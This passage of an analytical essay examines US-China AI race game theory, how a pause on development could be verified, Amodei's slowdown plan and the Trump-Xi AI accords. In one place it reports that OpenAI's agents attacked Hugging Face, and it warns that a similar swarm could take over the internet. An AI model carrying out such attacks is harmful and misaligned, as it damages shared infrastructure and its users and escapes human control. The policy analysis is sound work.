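| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. At *C* = 3, in the world they call Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. At *C* = 10, in the world called Safe Harmony, each state should pause even if its rival races. In this example, Preemption gives way to Trust when *C* reaches about 1.6, and Trust gives way to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

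The fourth world, Subversion, can arise when one state is well ahead. Suppose *C* is 3 and the United States would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The United States would pause even if China raced, because it would still win two-thirds of the time and would then be safe. China would race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

In the model, a longer American lead makes the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. Two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, but if the United States has a 90% chance of winning, China will keep to the pause only if *C* is at least 3.7. This is a problem for anyone who wants to lengthen the American lead in order to slow down, because tighter export controls could make an American slowdown safer for the United States but a joint one harder to achieve.

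### What drives the result

The cost of losing control matters most, but the other inputs move the thresholds a good deal. Each row below changes one thing in the first example and applies the paper's formulas again:

| | *C* needed for a mutual pause to hold | *C* needed for both to pause even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
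| Speed matters less to who wins | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21 |
| One state is a 90% favourite | 3.7 | 17 |

If *W* is below about 0.39, a mutual pause holds even when *C* is zero. So people who doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance have reason to think a joint pause is possible, even if they aren't very worried about losing control.

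A higher risk makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but pausing alone harder to justify, because of the model's assumption that a state which gives up more safety gains more speed. Roussel and colleagues chose a risk of 15% after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with over 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These surveys support taking the risk seriously, but they can't establish whether it is 5% or 30%.

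The model also assumes that someone still builds superintelligence when both states pause, and that the extra care makes it perfectly safe, so its "pause" is not quite a moratorium. The conclusion still holds without either assumption, but only if the countries are more afraid. If pausing cut the risk only to 5%, a mutual pause would need a *C* of 2.0 instead of 1.6. If both countries really stopped, and each valued this at 0.5, a country that cheated would be sure to win, and *C* would have to be at least 2.3.

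Leaders act on the cost they perceive, which the paper argues is rising. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gained over 30,000 signatures, polls in which most Americans favoured caution, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But President Trump has revoked that order, and *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The evidence that *C* is rising is much stronger for the public than for Trump, who would have to sign an agreement.

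The model also gives both leaders the same *C*. If one of two equal states had a *C* of 1 and the other a *C* of 3, the first would race regardless and the second would race in response. The paper lists other omissions, including decisions that unfold over time and presidents who face elections every four years. It also leaves out what a country earns from AI before anyone builds superintelligence, which a 2026 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon includes. Those earnings make it more expensive to stop early.

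### What inspectors would have to check

In the Trust world, a state pauses only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs above, it needs to be at least 79% confident when *C* is 2, 48% when *C* is 3 and 20% when *C* is 5. Frightened leaders could therefore accept rough inspections, while less worried ones would want something close to proof. Roussel and colleagues do not model verification and say only that a lack of it could make a moratorium infeasible.

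Large computing sites are the easiest part to check. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes, and has to get rid of the resulting heat. A room with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a large office building. Inspectors could find the big sites by satellite, but to rule out many small ones they would need to count chips as they left the factory.

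A 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles offers a precedent for that kind of counting. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. For 13 years, they checked what came out of the gates. But chips are much smaller than missiles, companies already own millions of them, and smugglers have moved some across borders without leaving reliable records.

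A limit on training runs is harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Suppose an agreement banned runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which Biden's order required companies to report. A site with 100,000 H100s could do that many in about a month, while one with 1,000 would need eight years. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result tenfold in two years, as Aschenbrenner's trend implies, the smaller site could then match the banned run's result in under ten months. The two governments would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

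Verification is weakest for research done by AI. A company can use a finished model to improve its software without any unusually large training run. If it moved 5% of its chips from serving customers to research, its electricity bill would look the same. Inspectors would need to see what the models were working on, which is what a company least wants a rival to know.

METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up at Anthropic suggests that a limit on the speed-up would be hard to verify. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could not rule out figures as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Verifying a cap of 1.5 times would require far more precise measurements, taken at an organization with a reason to conceal its progress.

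The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a country can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly in laboratories that looked civilian. AI companies could disguise banned research even more easily, because it would use the same buildings and machines as their ordinary business.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

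In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing AI down without stopping it. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development sharply that summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
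2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, because competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and banks already work with supervisors on site. But the Chinese government might not trust an American evaluator's assurances, even if the US government did, and it is hard to imagine either government letting the other's inspectors work inside its best laboratory.

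In 2023, Amodei thought calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time would now be useful. This answers the common objection that a slowdown only postpones the danger, provided companies spend that time on safety.

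Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, also called for slower development that month. Their support made it harder to dismiss the idea as one company's strategy. But calling for a slowdown is easy while everyone can say they are waiting for the others. Anthropic's commitment in September covered evaluators and did not include slowing down.

One criticism was that slowing down would benefit China. Suppose that American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies did not slow. If China is four to nine months behind, as tests of released models suggest, it would catch up in 8 to 18 months. By then the slowdown would have gained only four to nine months, short of the extra year or two Amodei wants. Chinese companies might also slow somewhat, since they learn from American models, but probably not enough to make up the difference. On these figures, his plan depends on the third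 step, the one he is least sure about.

Others said that Anthropic was trying to regulate its rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused the company of this before, and Xiao Qian made a similar accusation from Beijing. Fixed costs such as resident evaluators would burden small companies most, so the rules could protect the leaders. A speed limit on only the most advanced models would instead let others catch up. The accusation is a good reason to read the details of any law closely, but it has little bearing on whether a slowdown would make AI safer.

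In November, Amodei made the national part of the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and said the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Roussel and colleagues do not include such a middle option in their model, and they expect that it would be rational only under "very specific circumstances".

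### Trump's response

Trump first reacted to the September essay by saying he wanted to stay ahead of China. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

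Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord could lead more companies to adopt the first part of his plan. But a voluntary promise to have good controls does not limit anyone's speed, and a company under pressure from a competitor can interpret it loosely.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House's version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts of the two meetings differ in places:

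| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Says "AI" and mentions no such agreement |
| September: talks | Views on risks and benefits, next exchange by November | The same, next exchange in November |
| September: incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| November: military use | Humans must take part in major decisions | Not mentioned |
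| November: human control | Humans must be involved in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The difference in names is less important than it looks. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including chatbots, so the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that he expects AI far beyond human ability. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting uses the term once, in reporting Trump's remarks about cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

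Neither Stan's nor Xinhua's version of the September agreement defines what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Washington might well have treated the attack on Hugging Face, for example, as a domestic matter, even though people all over the world use the platform. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but a government that reports such an incident also reveals something about what its AI can do.

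The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a broader understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse of AI together, and that the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". The Chinese text of his briefing adds that both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control. His remark about guarding against each other can easily be read as a complaint about export controls, so Beijing may see cooperation on safety and access to chips as parts of one bargain, while Amodei and the American government want to keep them separate.

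The two governments also disagree about who should make global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Two days after the Chinese announcement, Xinhua quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but was also willing to talk to Washington directly. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

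Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in any major military operation, and that AI should not act autonomously in such operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the agreement includes other safeguards but does not list them. These safeguards are the closest the meeting came to producing joint guardrails on AI.

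The Chinese account, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks but does not mention a military commitment. The leaders may have agreed on one in private, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound firmer than it was. By contrast, Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries. Other countries can't treat the newer and broader commitment as a Chinese promise until Beijing confirms it.

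Even a confirmed promise would be vague. A tired officer who approves a machine's list of 200 targets in ten minutes is "involved", and neither side has said which operations are "major". Nobody outside the command room could check whether the promise was kept. It could still reduce the danger of a war that no person chose to start, but it would not slow the development of superintelligence.

### What the leaders seem to believe

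Two countries can set up a communication channel and keep racing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal then grew from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. The two governments wanted to avoid an accidental war while still competing, and Trump and Xi may want the same. The Chinese and American militaries also agreed in September to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

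The American side talks as if it were in a race. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. But Bessent also confirmed that China could still buy the H200, and the danger he described was cyberattacks, not Chinese domination of the world. Those two facts fit a belief in a long and serious competition better than a belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

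Xi's remarks are harder to interpret. He has repeatedly called for human control of AI, which he might do because he fears losing control of superintelligence, wants to look responsible, or wants easier access to chips. He has not publicly offered to limit Chinese development in exchange for American limits, and Trump has not asked him to. Either step would reveal much more about their intentions than another statement about safety.

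Neither meeting produced a limit on training runs or AI research, or any right to inspect. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions still unresolved after September. Bessent's and Xinhua's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention the AI dialogue due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the American hosts have already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

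### Keeping options open

RAND's 2026 Freedom of Action strategy is a policy for people who can't decide whether the premises of the race argument are true. The United States would keep its options open instead of committing to one view of where AI is going. This is attractive because the evidence could change quickly. A government could regret committing to a race if nobody can control what it builds, or committing to a halt if its rival never stopped.

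Some measures would help whichever premises turn out to be true. Better security at laboratories would protect a country's lead in a race, and would stop criminals from stealing models even if there were no race. Legal authority to stop a dangerous training run imposes little burden until someone uses it. Inspection methods are especially worth starting on early because they take time to develop. If they take two years and leaders become frightened only one year before superintelligence arrives, an agreement may come too late even if both countries want it.

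But a country can't keep every option open at once. Once a company publishes a model's weights, no government can recall them, and chips sold to China stay there. To stay able to race, the United States has to build data centres and stockpile chips, which will look to Chinese planners much like racing. If it also wants to be able to slow down, it has to show China enough of its own work to be believed, which gives away some of its lead.

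The strategy also needs a rule for when to choose. Otherwise, officials may keep waiting for better evidence while companies make the choice for them. A government could, for example, commit in advance to seeking a joint limit if evaluators found that AI was doing nearly all the research and that each doubling of software efficiency was taking less time than the last. As a smaller step, it could agree with Beijing now on which events the incident channel should cover and rehearse a call before the first real one.
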